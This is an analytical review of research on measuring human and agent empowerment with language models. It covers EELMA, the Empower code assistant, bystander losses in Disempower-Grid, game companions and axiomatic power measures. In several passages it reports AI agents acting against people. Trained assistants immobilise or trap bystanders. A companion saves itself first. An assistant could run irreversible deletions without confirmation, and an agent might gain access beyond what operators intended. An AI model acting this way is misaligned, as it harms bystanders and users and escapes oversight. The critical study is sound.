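When a person works with a language model, both act mostly by writing. An action is a message, a command or a line of code, and the future state is a document, a web page or a conversation.

Language models build text from *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible messages of 20 tokens, almost all of them gibberish that nobody would write. Searching for the maximising distribution doesn't help. If a document keeps whatever someone types, every message leads to a different document, so the capacity is $20 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 332$ bits wherever typing is possible, whether on a blank page or in a half-finished contract. Effective empowerment avoids this problem by drawing actions from the writer's own behaviour, which gives no weight to strings that nobody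 writes.

A second difficulty is that the same state can be worded in different ways. A method that counts exact strings treats "The agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at (2, 1)" as two states. If the wording of the present state never repeats, the log contains only one action for each description, and the estimated mutual information is zero. If only the wording of the future state varies, every action seems to lead to a new state, and the estimate is too high.

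### EELMA

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapted the contrastive method of Myers and colleagues to text. They wanted to measure how capable an agent is without writing tasks for it, so they estimated the agent's own empowerment, not a person's. Their agents are language models that read a description of the situation, write an action and receive a new description. Their method, EELMA, takes logs of these exchanges and passes each text through a pretrained *embedding model*, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. A small trainable network then compresses each list to 32 numbers. These shorter lists replace the raw states and actions in the two contrastive losses, with futures from other logs as the wrong answers. The estimate is the difference between the two inner products, averaged over the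 log.

That difference still contains an unknown constant. The constant was harmless in an assistant's reward, but EELMA reports the number itself, so the constant shifts the result. It may also differ between two estimators trained on different logs.

### Comparison with direct counting

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games small enough for counting. In one, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with four boxes. In the other, it played the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the puzzle has 81 positions. In the grid game, the estimates followed the expected order, with the lowest for an agent shut in by fixed boxes, a higher one when it had an open route, and the highest when it could move the boxes.

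The typical error per state (root mean square) was 0.056 bits on the grid and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. These errors are about 42% and 54% of the averages from direct counting, which were 0.134 and 0.295 bits.

Song and colleagues then had a language model reword every description. On the grid, the average from direct counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits, while EELMA's barely changed (0.149 before and 0.155 after). The Tower of Hanoi results conflict. The main results give EELMA an error of 0.127 bits on reworded descriptions, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits, far below the 0.295 from direct counting. If both figures weight the states equally, they can't describe the same run, because the typical error can't be smaller than the gap between the averages. Some of the reworded descriptions may also have lost details of where the disks were.

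The embedding model strongly affects accuracy. On the reworded grid, the error was 0.107 bits with the embedding model fixed and 0.056 bits with light additional training. Heavier training made the estimator collapse. The embedding model in effect determines which features of the future state count, something designers of earlier estimators decided explicitly. If it gives "send £100" and "send £1,000" nearly identical numbers, the estimate will miss most of the difference between them.

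A language model given a definition of empowerment and the recorded transitions produced scores 10 to 25 times higher than direct counting did. The size of this gap means little, because the model was prompted for a score from 0 to 10 rather than a value in bits. Comparing how the two methods ranked the states would have been more informative.

### Reasoning, memory and model size

The estimates depended strongly on how the agent was set up. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting (*chain-of-thought*), effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a 4-by-4 grid with six movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised the Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the Qwen2.5 family, but size made no clear difference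 in the Gemma and Llama families. Across these variations, agents with higher scores tended to earn more reward.

A plausible reason is that weak agents attempt many illegal moves, which change nothing. Song and colleagues found that legal moves scored significantly higher than illegal ones in both games. They also compared effective empowerment with capacity, which they computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. With more boxes or disks, the agents fell further short of capacity.

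The scores also depend on the goals the agents received. On the grid, each agent's instructions named a randomly chosen destination that the state description left out, so the variety of destinations counts as influence. A perfect agent sent to the same destination every time could score zero, as could a person with a fixed habit. EELMA needs no reward function, but its scores can reflect competence only if the log covers a variety of goals.

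### Web browsing

The larger test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues added goals written by a language model to make the logs more varied. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment correlated with discounted reward at 0.83 to 0.94, but these correlations are based on only three models. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, where Song and colleagues suggest the agents had trouble reasoning about prices rather than navigating.

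Discounted reward gives less credit for slow successes, and this affects the result. The table lists two of the sites.

| Site and model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| Reddit, GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| Reddit, o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 bits |
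| Shopping, GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 bits |
| Shopping, o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 bits |

On Reddit, o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest estimated empowerment. On the shopping site, GPT-4o completed the fewest but had the highest. The estimates therefore reflect how quickly an agent completes tasks more than whether it can complete them.

A later version of the paper added a fourth model and pooled all 16 combinations of model and site. The rank correlation with discounted reward was then only 0.39, below the roughly 0.50 needed for significance at the 5% level with 16 points. It was still higher than the correlations for simpler measures, such as the variety of actions (0.09) or of pages visited (0.16). On a second benchmark, in which agents handle airline and retail customers, the correlation was 0.71, but from only six points. In the retail tasks, small models produced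 many different invalid actions and hardly ever succeeded.

In an experiment on individual actions, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration page, so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a correct password scored 0.210 bits on average, and typing a wrong one scored −0.152 bits. Song and colleagues propose using jumps in this score to detect an agent gaining more access than its operators intended.

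Correct passwords clearly scored higher than wrong ones, but the average score for wrong passwords was negative. An action's true score is a divergence, which can't be negative, so those estimates were at least 0.152 bits too low on average. That error is not much smaller than the score for a correct password. All the agents in these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has shown that the correlations hold for current models.

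### An assistant that completes only predictable text

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues turned to the person's empowerment. Their assistant suggests code to a programmer as they work, and the programmer can accept or reject each suggestion. Such assistants often guess what the programmer wants and write a long passage that the programmer has to check and delete. The researchers propose training the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

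The argument starts from effective empowerment. Let $s$ be the code so far, $A$ the text the person writes next, and $S^+$ a later version of the code. Then

$$I(A;S^+\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S^+,s) \le H(A\mid s)$$

The inequality holds because the second entropy can't be negative. If other people can easily predict what the person will write, $H(A\mid s)$ is close to zero, and so is the person's effective empowerment at that point.

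If the later code still contains what the person wrote, reading it removes all uncertainty about $A$, so the second entropy is zero and the bound is exact. Effective empowerment then equals the unpredictability of the writing, regardless of what the writing brings about. The two differ only if the person later deletes the text, or if the future state includes only certain features, such as whether the program passes its tests. Ellis and colleagues don't estimate the second entropy.

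Computing the first one would require the probability of everything the person might write. Ellis and colleagues make two substitutions. They replace the average over possible texts with the one text the person wrote, $a$, and they replace the person's own probabilities $\pi_H$ with those of a pretrained language model, $\hat\pi$:

$$H(A\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 \pi_H(A\mid s)\right] \approx -\log_2 \hat\pi(a\mid s)$$

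A single sample can be far from the average. For the person in the hall with four exits, whose choices had an entropy of 0.24 bits, the estimate would be 0.04 bits after the usual exit and 6.64 bits after a rare one. So the estimate for a single text is not an upper bound on anything. Averaged over many texts by the same person, it is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\left[-\log_2 \hat\pi(A\mid s)\right] = H(A\mid s) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_H\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

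A language model that predicts the person badly therefore makes the average too high, never too low.

The method, called Empower, uses this estimate to prepare training examples. It cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation $a_{1:i}$ that the language model considers sufficiently likely:

$$i^* = \max\left\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(a_{1:i}\mid s) < \eta\,\right\}$$

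This is the same as requiring the whole continuation to have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next six tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Their running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.84, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.04. With $\eta = 0.32$, the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens. Raising $\eta$ to 4 lowers the limit to 0.06, and the assistant learns to suggest the first five.

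Training is then ordinary imitation of these continuations. It requires no reward, simulator or user ratings, so it needs far fewer resources than the trial and error in the cooking game. But the rule omits part of the earlier objective, which is how much influence the programmer will have once the assistant has finished.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models as assistants on 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, had written those solutions, so the training data contained no human code. Gemma-3-27B then simulated a programmer working on 554 new problems. In each round, the assistant proposed a completion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to 10 tokens of its own.

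The comparison assistants were untrained models, with or without a limit on suggestion length, and models trained to imitate the programmer's next 10 or 20 tokens regardless of how predictable those tokens were. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, using that model's solutions for training. The table lists the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best comparison assistant.

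| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best comparison | Llama as programmer: Empower | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Standard errors are about two percentage points, so all six differences are convincing except the one for Qwen3-8B with Llama. The project page claims an average improvement of 192% over a model trained by imitation. In the tabulated results, the average improvement over imitating 20 tokens is smaller, at 117% with Gemma and 98% with Llama. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure.

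Empower also came first on a score that gives less credit for a correct program the more the programmer had to read and write:

$$\text{score} = 0.999^{\,0.1\,\times\,\text{tokens read}\,+\,0.5\,\times\,\text{tokens written}}$$

A correct program scores 0.87 if the programmer read 400 suggested tokens and wrote 200, and a wrong program scores zero. How often the programmer accepted suggestions was a poor measure of how much they helped. With Llama as the programmer, an untrained model limited to 10 tokens had the highest acceptance rate for all three assistant models, but the programmer solved fewer problems with it than with Empower.

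The simulation favoured a cautious assistant because the programmer couldn't change code once it was in the file, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin the program. The experiment also didn't test the simulated programmer without an assistant. Empower clearly did better than the other assistants, but part of its advantage may have come from interfering less.

### Tests with people

In a double-blind study, eighteen people each received one of two Python problems, simulating either a player on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked on it alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues had chosen this pair after a pilot study.

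| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment (p = 0.015), acceptance and deletion were significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.240). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, and a two-sided test of the enjoyment result, 14 people against 4, gives p = 0.03. People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21.

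This is reasonable evidence that programmers like an assistant that makes fewer and shorter suggestions. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind the assistant, because the study didn't include an equally brief assistant that chose its stopping points in some other way. The study also used a threshold of $\eta = 4$, while the simulations with Gemma used 0.32. At $\eta = 4$, training includes continuations that the language model gave a probability of only 7%, which is too low to call them "obvious".

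The study also didn't measure whether participants had more influence over their programs. Preference can't substitute for that measurement, because people may like an assistant for leaving decisions to them or for taking decisions away. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

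### Predictable text with large consequences

The bound implies that a person's effective empowerment is low where their next action is predictable. An assistant that writes predictable text therefore takes over little of the person's empowerment by this measure. The bound does not imply that effective empowerment is high where the next action is unpredictable, because that action may have no effect on anything that matters. The stakes can also be high even when effective empowerment is low.

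Suppose a programmer is writing a script that copies customer records to a new server and then deletes the originals. The programmer writes the line that deletes the originals 95% of the time, and stops to check the copy first the other 5%. Elsewhere in the script, the programmer has to name a temporary variable and is equally likely to choose any of 32 names.

| Next piece of text | Entropy | Effective empowerment if all text counts | Effective empowerment if only the records count |
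|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the originals or check first | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | at most 0.29 bits |
| Name of a variable | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 bits |

If training includes this script, both thresholds leave the name to the programmer and give the deletion to the assistant. A better choice of features would correct the score for the name but not for the deletion, which scores low for the same reason as the rarely used fire exit. Correcting the deletion's score would require a measure of the stakes, which the method leaves out because it doesn't need to know what the person values.

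In a code editor the risk is limited, because the programmer sees the suggestion and can reject it. Ellis and colleagues also imagine assistants that carry out predictable actions automatically. Such an assistant would delete the originals every time, including the one time in 20 when the programmer would have checked first. Predictability is a poor reason to skip confirmation when an action can't be undone.

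### How the human model divides the work

The language model $\hat\pi$ stands in for the person, so its knowledge determines which text the assistant takes over. For $\hat\pi$, Ellis and colleagues used the untrained version of each assistant and gave it only the code so far, not the problem the code was meant to solve. If they had included the problem, the model would have been able to predict much more of the solution, and the assistant would have learned to write more of it.

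A stronger language model has a similar effect. Suppose that, for the same programmer and task, it gives every token of a routine program a probability of 0.99, where a weaker one gives 0.95. With $\eta = 0.32$, the longest continuation that qualifies grows from 4 tokens to 22. With $\eta = 4$, it grows from 54 to 275, which could be the entire program. Keeping the programmer's share constant would require lowering $\eta$ whenever the model improves, and the theory doesn't specify by how much.

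Predictions based on people in general can also misjudge an individual. Someone who always names a loop counter `k` is predictable, but a model that gives `k` a probability of one in ten assigns the choice 3.3 bits. At the lower threshold, the assistant would leave the name to the programmer as though it were a decision. A model trained on that programmer's own code would predict `k`, so the assistant would write it. But that model would also predict the programmer's habitual mistakes, and the assistant would write those too, as text the programmer was going to write anyway.

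## From 2025: how empowering one person affects another

An assistant usually works in a place that several people share. A nurse's robot can stand in a patient's way, and a manager's scheduling assistant can reserve the meeting rooms that everyone else needs. An estimate based on the nurse's or the manager's actions misses these effects because it includes other people only as a source of noise and leaves out their options.

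*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang and colleagues at the University of Washington, measures how much such an assistant disempowers a *bystander*, someone who is present but whom the assistant doesn't serve. Older safety methods penalise an AI system for making states unreachable, but they can fail to penalise a loss of influence. For example, if the assistant takes over a gate that a bystander used to open with a button, the bystander can still get through but no longer controls the gate.

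### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues define the score of person $i$ as effective empowerment over $H$ steps, and add it up over an episode:

$$E_i(s;\pi_A) = I(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid s), \qquad J_i(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t E_i(S_t;\pi_A)\right]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy. The assistant learns to maximise the user's total, $J_U$. The bystander's loss is the difference from a reference policy, such as an assistant that acts at random:

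$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

A positive $D_B$ means the assistant has disempowered the bystander. Its value depends on the reference used for comparison, because a random assistant also gets in people's way. For example, a bystander's total might be 10 bits with no assistant, 9 with a random one and 9.5 with the trained one. The trained assistant then causes a loss of 0.5 bits compared with having no assistant, but no loss compared with the random one.

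The experiments take place in a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. The user and the bystander walk to goal cells and receive a new goal whenever they reach one. Boxes and walls block their way. Both people follow fixed routes from a standard path-planning algorithm. In some versions the assistant occupies a cell and can push or pull the boxes next to it, and in others it has no body and can move any box. An assistant trained on empowerment doesn't observe anyone's goal.

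The program that computes the scores departs from the definition:

1. It fixes one person's first action and draws everyone else's at random.
2. It lets everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps, and records where that person ends up.
3. It repeats this many times for each possible first action, then computes the mutual information between the first action and the final position, giving all first actions equal weight.

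This is a random-rollout estimate, closer to the methods of 2020 than to effective empowerment. Under the definition itself, both people would score close to zero, because the state includes their goals and a planner's moves are predictable. But substituting random actions for their own means the results describe where random walkers could go rather than what these people would do. The rollouts also ignore the assistant's policy, so the assistant can change a score only by changing the situation, for instance by leaving a box in a doorway.

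### One box, two people

The clearest case is a layout where the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant frees the user by moving right, but this pushes a box into the entrance to a hallway and traps the bystander inside. Yang and colleagues note that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box.

To see how the scores change in a simplified version, suppose each person can move in four directions or stay put, the horizon is one step, and nobody else moves during that step. The assistant stands in the only cell the user could enter, and the bystander stands in the hallway with a free cell on either side.

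At first, all five of the user's actions have the same result, so the user scores 0 bits. Two of the bystander's actions lead to new cells and three leave the bystander in place, which gives a score of 1.37 bits. If the assistant pushes the box to the right, the user can enter the cell the box was in and scores 0.72 bits. The box now fills one of the bystander's two free cells, so the bystander's score falls to 0.72 bits.

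| Assistant's action | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 bits | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Push the box to the right | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| Step aside | 0.72 bits | 1.37 bits | 2.09 bits |

An assistant that maximises the user's score has no reason to step aside rather than push the box, or to pull the box back afterwards. The trained assistant never pulled it back.

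Yang and colleagues call an action like this push a *local tradeoff*, because it raises the user's long-term score and lowers the bystander's relative to the reference. In a theorem, they claim that such actions add up to an overall loss for the bystander whenever $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$. Here $\delta_B$ is the bystander's smallest loss from one of these actions, $\eta$ is the discounted number of extra times the trained assistant chooses them, and $\epsilon$ is a limit on the bystander's gains elsewhere.

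As stated, the condition appears to count the same loss more than once, because each action's long-term score already includes everything that follows. Suppose the assistant gives the bystander 2 bits for one step and then keeps them at zero, while the reference assistant would have given them 0.01 bits at every later step. With a discount of 0.99, the later losses total about 1 bit, so the bystander ends up about 1 bit ahead. But $\eta\,\delta_B$ counts the 1-bit loss again at every later step and comes to about 98, so the theorem would wrongly imply an overall loss.

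### Other people as noise

In another version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. Although its only reward was the user's empowerment, it froze the bystander more often as training went on. As it did, the user's score rose and the bystander's fell.

A plausible reason is that a moving bystander makes the results of the user's actions less predictable. Suppose the user is equally likely to stay put or step into a narrow passage, and the bystander is in the passage half the time. The step then fails half the time, and the user's choice carries 0.31 bits of information about where the user ends up. If the assistant freezes the bystander outside the passage, the choice carries 1 bit. The user's score can therefore reward the assistant for immobilising other people even when they don't compete with the user for anything.

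Shah and colleagues build this interference into the Gaussian approximation. For two agents that each control one quantity, it becomes

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{1 + \kappa^2 p'}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2 p$ is the strength of the agent's own effect and $\kappa^2 p'$ is the strength of the other agent's effect on it. If these are 4 and 3, the agent has 0.5 bits. If the other agent stops moving, it has 1.16.

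In one experiment, an elastic tendon connected two pendulums, each of which sought its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it tended to stand upright and restrain the other. When their strengths were similar, both could stand up, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When one maximised the other's empowerment, the other needed less power of its own to stand up. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it flew against the rest. The others aligned with one another and gave up their freedom of direction. These agents don't represent people, but the results show the same conflict between one agent's empowerment and another's in systems without boxes or hallways.

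### How often bystanders lose

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite bystander losses in 27 to 56% of procedurally generated environments, while the latest version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives 27 to 96%. Both ranges are correct. The narrower one covers only assistants that maximise the user's empowerment. The wider one also includes assistants that know the user's goal and maximise the user's chance of reaching it. The 96% comes from the worst condition for these assistants, so knowing the goal didn't protect bystanders.

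These percentages don't estimate how common such losses would be in ordinary buildings. The program that generates the layouts picks a starting cell where it can trap the user with boxes, so the user has much to gain. It puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's route, which leaves the bystander with a clear path to lose. The definition also counts any loss above zero, so the rates don't indicate how large the losses were.

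In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues tested whether the problem depends on what people want. They kept the hallway layout's walls, boxes and starting positions, and generated 110 variations with different positions for the goals and for a key that people had to collect first. The empowerment-based assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. This is good evidence that the bottleneck, rather than a conflict between goals, caused the loss, but all 110 variations share the same bottleneck.

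In hand-designed layouts, four objectives based on the user's empowerment or choice, none of which requires knowing the user's goal, all led to significant losses for the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but still disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. In the later experiments, greater capability didn't consistently increase the rate of loss.

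### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment, $J_U + J_B$. Yang and colleagues credit this joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues, 2020), which used it to help agents coordinate. In the simplified hallway, the joint objective makes stepping aside clearly the best action, without disadvantaging the user.

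The joint objective largely prevented losses in the 106 layouts where they had occurred. In the main results, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. An appendix to the earlier version reverses these figures, with a rise in 51 layouts and no rise in 55. The changes were small. The bystander's score averaged 2.08% above the random baseline in the layouts with a rise and 0.59% below it in the others, where the difference wasn't significant.

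Across the 106 layouts, the user reached goals significantly less often under the joint objective than with an assistant that served only the user, while the bystander reached them significantly more often (p < 0.001 for both). In the original hallway layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues had expected the joint objective to fail, and they leave open whether a personal assistant should accept this tradeoff.

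Adding bystanders' empowerment to the user's can work against the user as the number of bystanders grows. Suppose the assistant in the simplified hallway can't step aside and must either push the box or leave the user trapped. With one bystander, the sum is higher if it pushes, at 1.44 bits against 1.37. If two bystanders would each lose 0.65 bits, the sum is higher if it leaves the user trapped, at 2.74 bits against 2.17. A smaller weight on bystanders would change that decision, but somebody has to choose the weight. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives priority to people with little power instead of using a plain sum.

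The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do. This is easy on a grid where everyone has the same few moves, but much harder in a hospital corridor where some people use wheelchairs and others push beds.

### Coupled empowerment in game companions

Game researchers had combined the empowerment of several characters before anyone trained an assistant this way. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) designed a computer-controlled companion to support a player without a script for each situation. The companion seeks empowerment for both itself and the player. Salge and colleagues explain that it might shoot enemies that are trying to kill the player.

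Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used the same framework to build an opponent. Leaving out the averaging over possible next states, the character chooses the action that maximises

$$\alpha_C\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{character}} + \alpha_P\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}} + \alpha_T\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}}$$

The transfer term is the capacity from the character's actions to the player's sensors. It keeps the character close enough to affect the player later. Salge and Polani's transfer empowerment is measured in the other direction. The opponent's default weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, with a horizon of three steps. A companion has a positive $\alpha_P$, and changing the sign of that weight turns it into an opponent.

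A joint objective protects only the people it includes, and how much it protects them depends on their weights. An assistant that ignores a bystander gives that person a weight of zero. In the hallway, it can still make the same move as an adversary of the bystander, because pushing the box both raises the user's score and serves the adversary's aim. The companion's sum also leaves out the enemies the companion shoots, which is what the game's designers want.

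The companion also counts its own empowerment, unlike the assistants in Disempower-Grid. This gives it a reason to survive and remain useful, but it can put its own interests ahead of the player's, as Salge and Polani's companion did when it saved itself first.

Short horizons also missed some of the harm in the game. Losing health often doesn't limit a character's next few moves, so an injury leaves the score unchanged. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions fail in proportion to the health lost, so that when a character has one of its two health points left, its actions fail half the time. An injury could likewise leave a bystander's score unchanged unless the model represents how the injury limits later actions.

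The evidence for these characters is qualitative. Guckelsberger's thesis abstract on the QMUL Game AI Research Group website (2020) describes the companion and adversary studies as observational. The studies illustrate what the characters do but don't measure how much a player gains or what another character loses.

### Simulated bystanders

The bystanders in Disempower-Grid follow fixed policies and can't respond to the assistant as people would. A real person might ask the assistant to move the box, remove it themselves or complain to the user, and any of these could reduce the loss. Someone who is blocked repeatedly might instead stop using the hallway, so the harm would continue after the assistant cleared it. The experiments can't be used to tell which of these effects would be larger.

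They also can't show whether a lower score matters to the person. The bystanders reached more goals under the joint objective, which suggests that the score tracks something useful to them in those layouts. But the designers chose those goals, and every goal was a cell on the grid. A patient may care more about getting to one particular room than about how many places they can reach, and may be willing to wait for a nurse's robot to pass.

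*Who's in Charge?* examined real conversations with an AI assistant and found that severe potential for disempowerment was rare, though the assistant was used so widely that it still occurred thousands of times a day. The study looked at risks to users rather than bystanders, and it classified conversations rather than estimating anyone's influence in bits. A comparable study of bystanders would need records from people who never chose to use the assistant and may not know that it affected them.

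## 2026: comparing influence with the attainment of goals

An assistant rewarded for human empowerment helps people only if more influence makes it easier for them to get what they want. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that it does in the long run, so empowerment could stand in for most human values. Two papers from 2026 mathematically compare influence with goal attainment, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it.

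### Empowerment as a stand-in for values

Cannell starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to acquire the same things along the way, such as knowledge, money, health and allies. (Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges arguments that rely on this idea.) The further ahead people plan, the more their plans have in common. If $V$ is what a person values and $P$ is their power, Cannell expects that

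$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\left(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $f$ turns an objective into a plan. For someone patient enough, planning for power would lead to nearly the same actions as planning for their values. An AI system could then serve people without an accurate model of what they value. Cannell adds that people's values drift, so errors in a learned model of those values would compound, while power stays useful whatever people come to want.

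Cannell does not prove this relation and accepts that it holds only for some values. It also requires the right measure of power, and Cannell points out a problem with using capacity. Some string of characters, typed into a computer today, would give the typist control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Capacity includes that string like any other, so by this measure anyone with a keyboard already has power over the money. Cannell suggests counting only actions that a person could feasibly work out.

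Readers of the essay replied that people often want to use up their options. An AI system that aimed only to empower someone would have them save money and never spend it, and might try to persuade them to want power for its own sake. People also give up options to commit themselves, like environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree during a protest. Cannell answers that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value, which is why the title says "almost", and that the system could learn the short-term part separately.

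This answer requires a boundary between short and long term, which is hard to draw. One reader argued that too short a horizon would make the system short-sighted, while too long a horizon would lead it to never let people spend anything. The same reader cited the copilot that hovered instead of landing as a sign that a simple formula for empowerment can work against people's goals. Cannell replied that the game's short horizon was to blame, and that a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would gain more influence by landing. That seems right for the lander, but it doesn't show where to draw the boundary for a person's savings.

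Another reader's objection applies at any horizon. In the reader's example, a box encrypts everything a person does, and the result determines the fate of the universe. The person's capacity is enormous because different actions always lead to different futures. But the person has no idea which action leads to which future, so they can't use the box to get anything they want.

### Individual power

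Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure what a person could attain instead of how many outcomes their actions could produce. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, defines *individual power*, a successor to the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person has what they want. Goal attainment from state $s$ is

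$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and it is zero if the world ends without the goal. This is the probability that the person reaches $g$ when they try to, multiplied by $\gamma_h$ for every step it takes. Individual power adds up the results over a list of possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^\zeta$$

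An exponent $\zeta$ above 1 gives less weight to unreliable attainment. Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals immediately and with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits.

Capacity uses one probing distribution for all purposes. Individual power instead uses a separate policy for each goal, which describes what the person would do if they had that goal. The assistant doesn't need to know which goal the person has or how often they have each one.

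In the room with one door and three idle actions, suppose the possible goals are having the door open and having it shut. Ignoring the discount, a person who knows which action opens the door has 1 bit of individual power. The three idle actions lower the score under uniform sampling but not here, and a habit of always opening the door doesn't lower it either. The fire exit that people use one day in a thousand also counts fully, provided leaving by it is one of the possible goals.

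### Why the formula has this form

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, choosing the simplest of the several forms that the axioms allow for goal attainment itself. The axioms restrict the sum over goals much more.

One axiom requires individual power to rise when probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A person with a 90% chance of one goal and a 10% chance of another must score higher than a person with a 50% chance of each. If each probability is raised to the power $\zeta$ and the results are added, both people get 1 with $\zeta = 1$, but 0.82 and 0.50 with $\zeta = 2$, so $\zeta$ has to exceed 1. The axiom is a value judgement, because a person who is equally likely to have either goal succeeds half the time in both cases. An assistant that follows it would make easy goals more certain at the expense of difficult ones, which is bad for people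 whose goals are difficult.

Under another axiom, delaying every goal by the same factor must not change which of two states ranks higher. Together with the requirement that unreachable goals add nothing, this leaves only powers of $C$.

The logarithm comes from requiring individual power to add up across two unconnected worlds. The proof assumes that the probability of attaining a goal in both worlds is the product of the two separate values, which is correct without discounting. With discounting, two goals each one step away have separate values of $\gamma_h$, but attaining both together also takes one step, so the joint value is $\gamma_h$, not $\gamma_h^2$. With discounting, additivity therefore holds only approximately, and only when $\gamma_h$ is close to 1.

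Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$, partly for reasons of symmetry. Suppose eight buttons lead to eight different places, and the person wants to reach one of them. If they know which button leads where, they have 3 bits of individual power. If they have no idea, they reach any given place one time in eight, and the score is $\log_2(8 \times 1/64) = -3$ bits. At $\zeta = 2$, complete lack of control is as far below zero as complete control is above it. (The full measure can't be negative, because it requires a list in which the current state already satisfies at least one goal.)

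Capacity is 3 bits in both cases. The buttons work like a small version of the encrypting box, which scores low on individual power because that measure accounts for what the person knows.

### Modelling a fallible person

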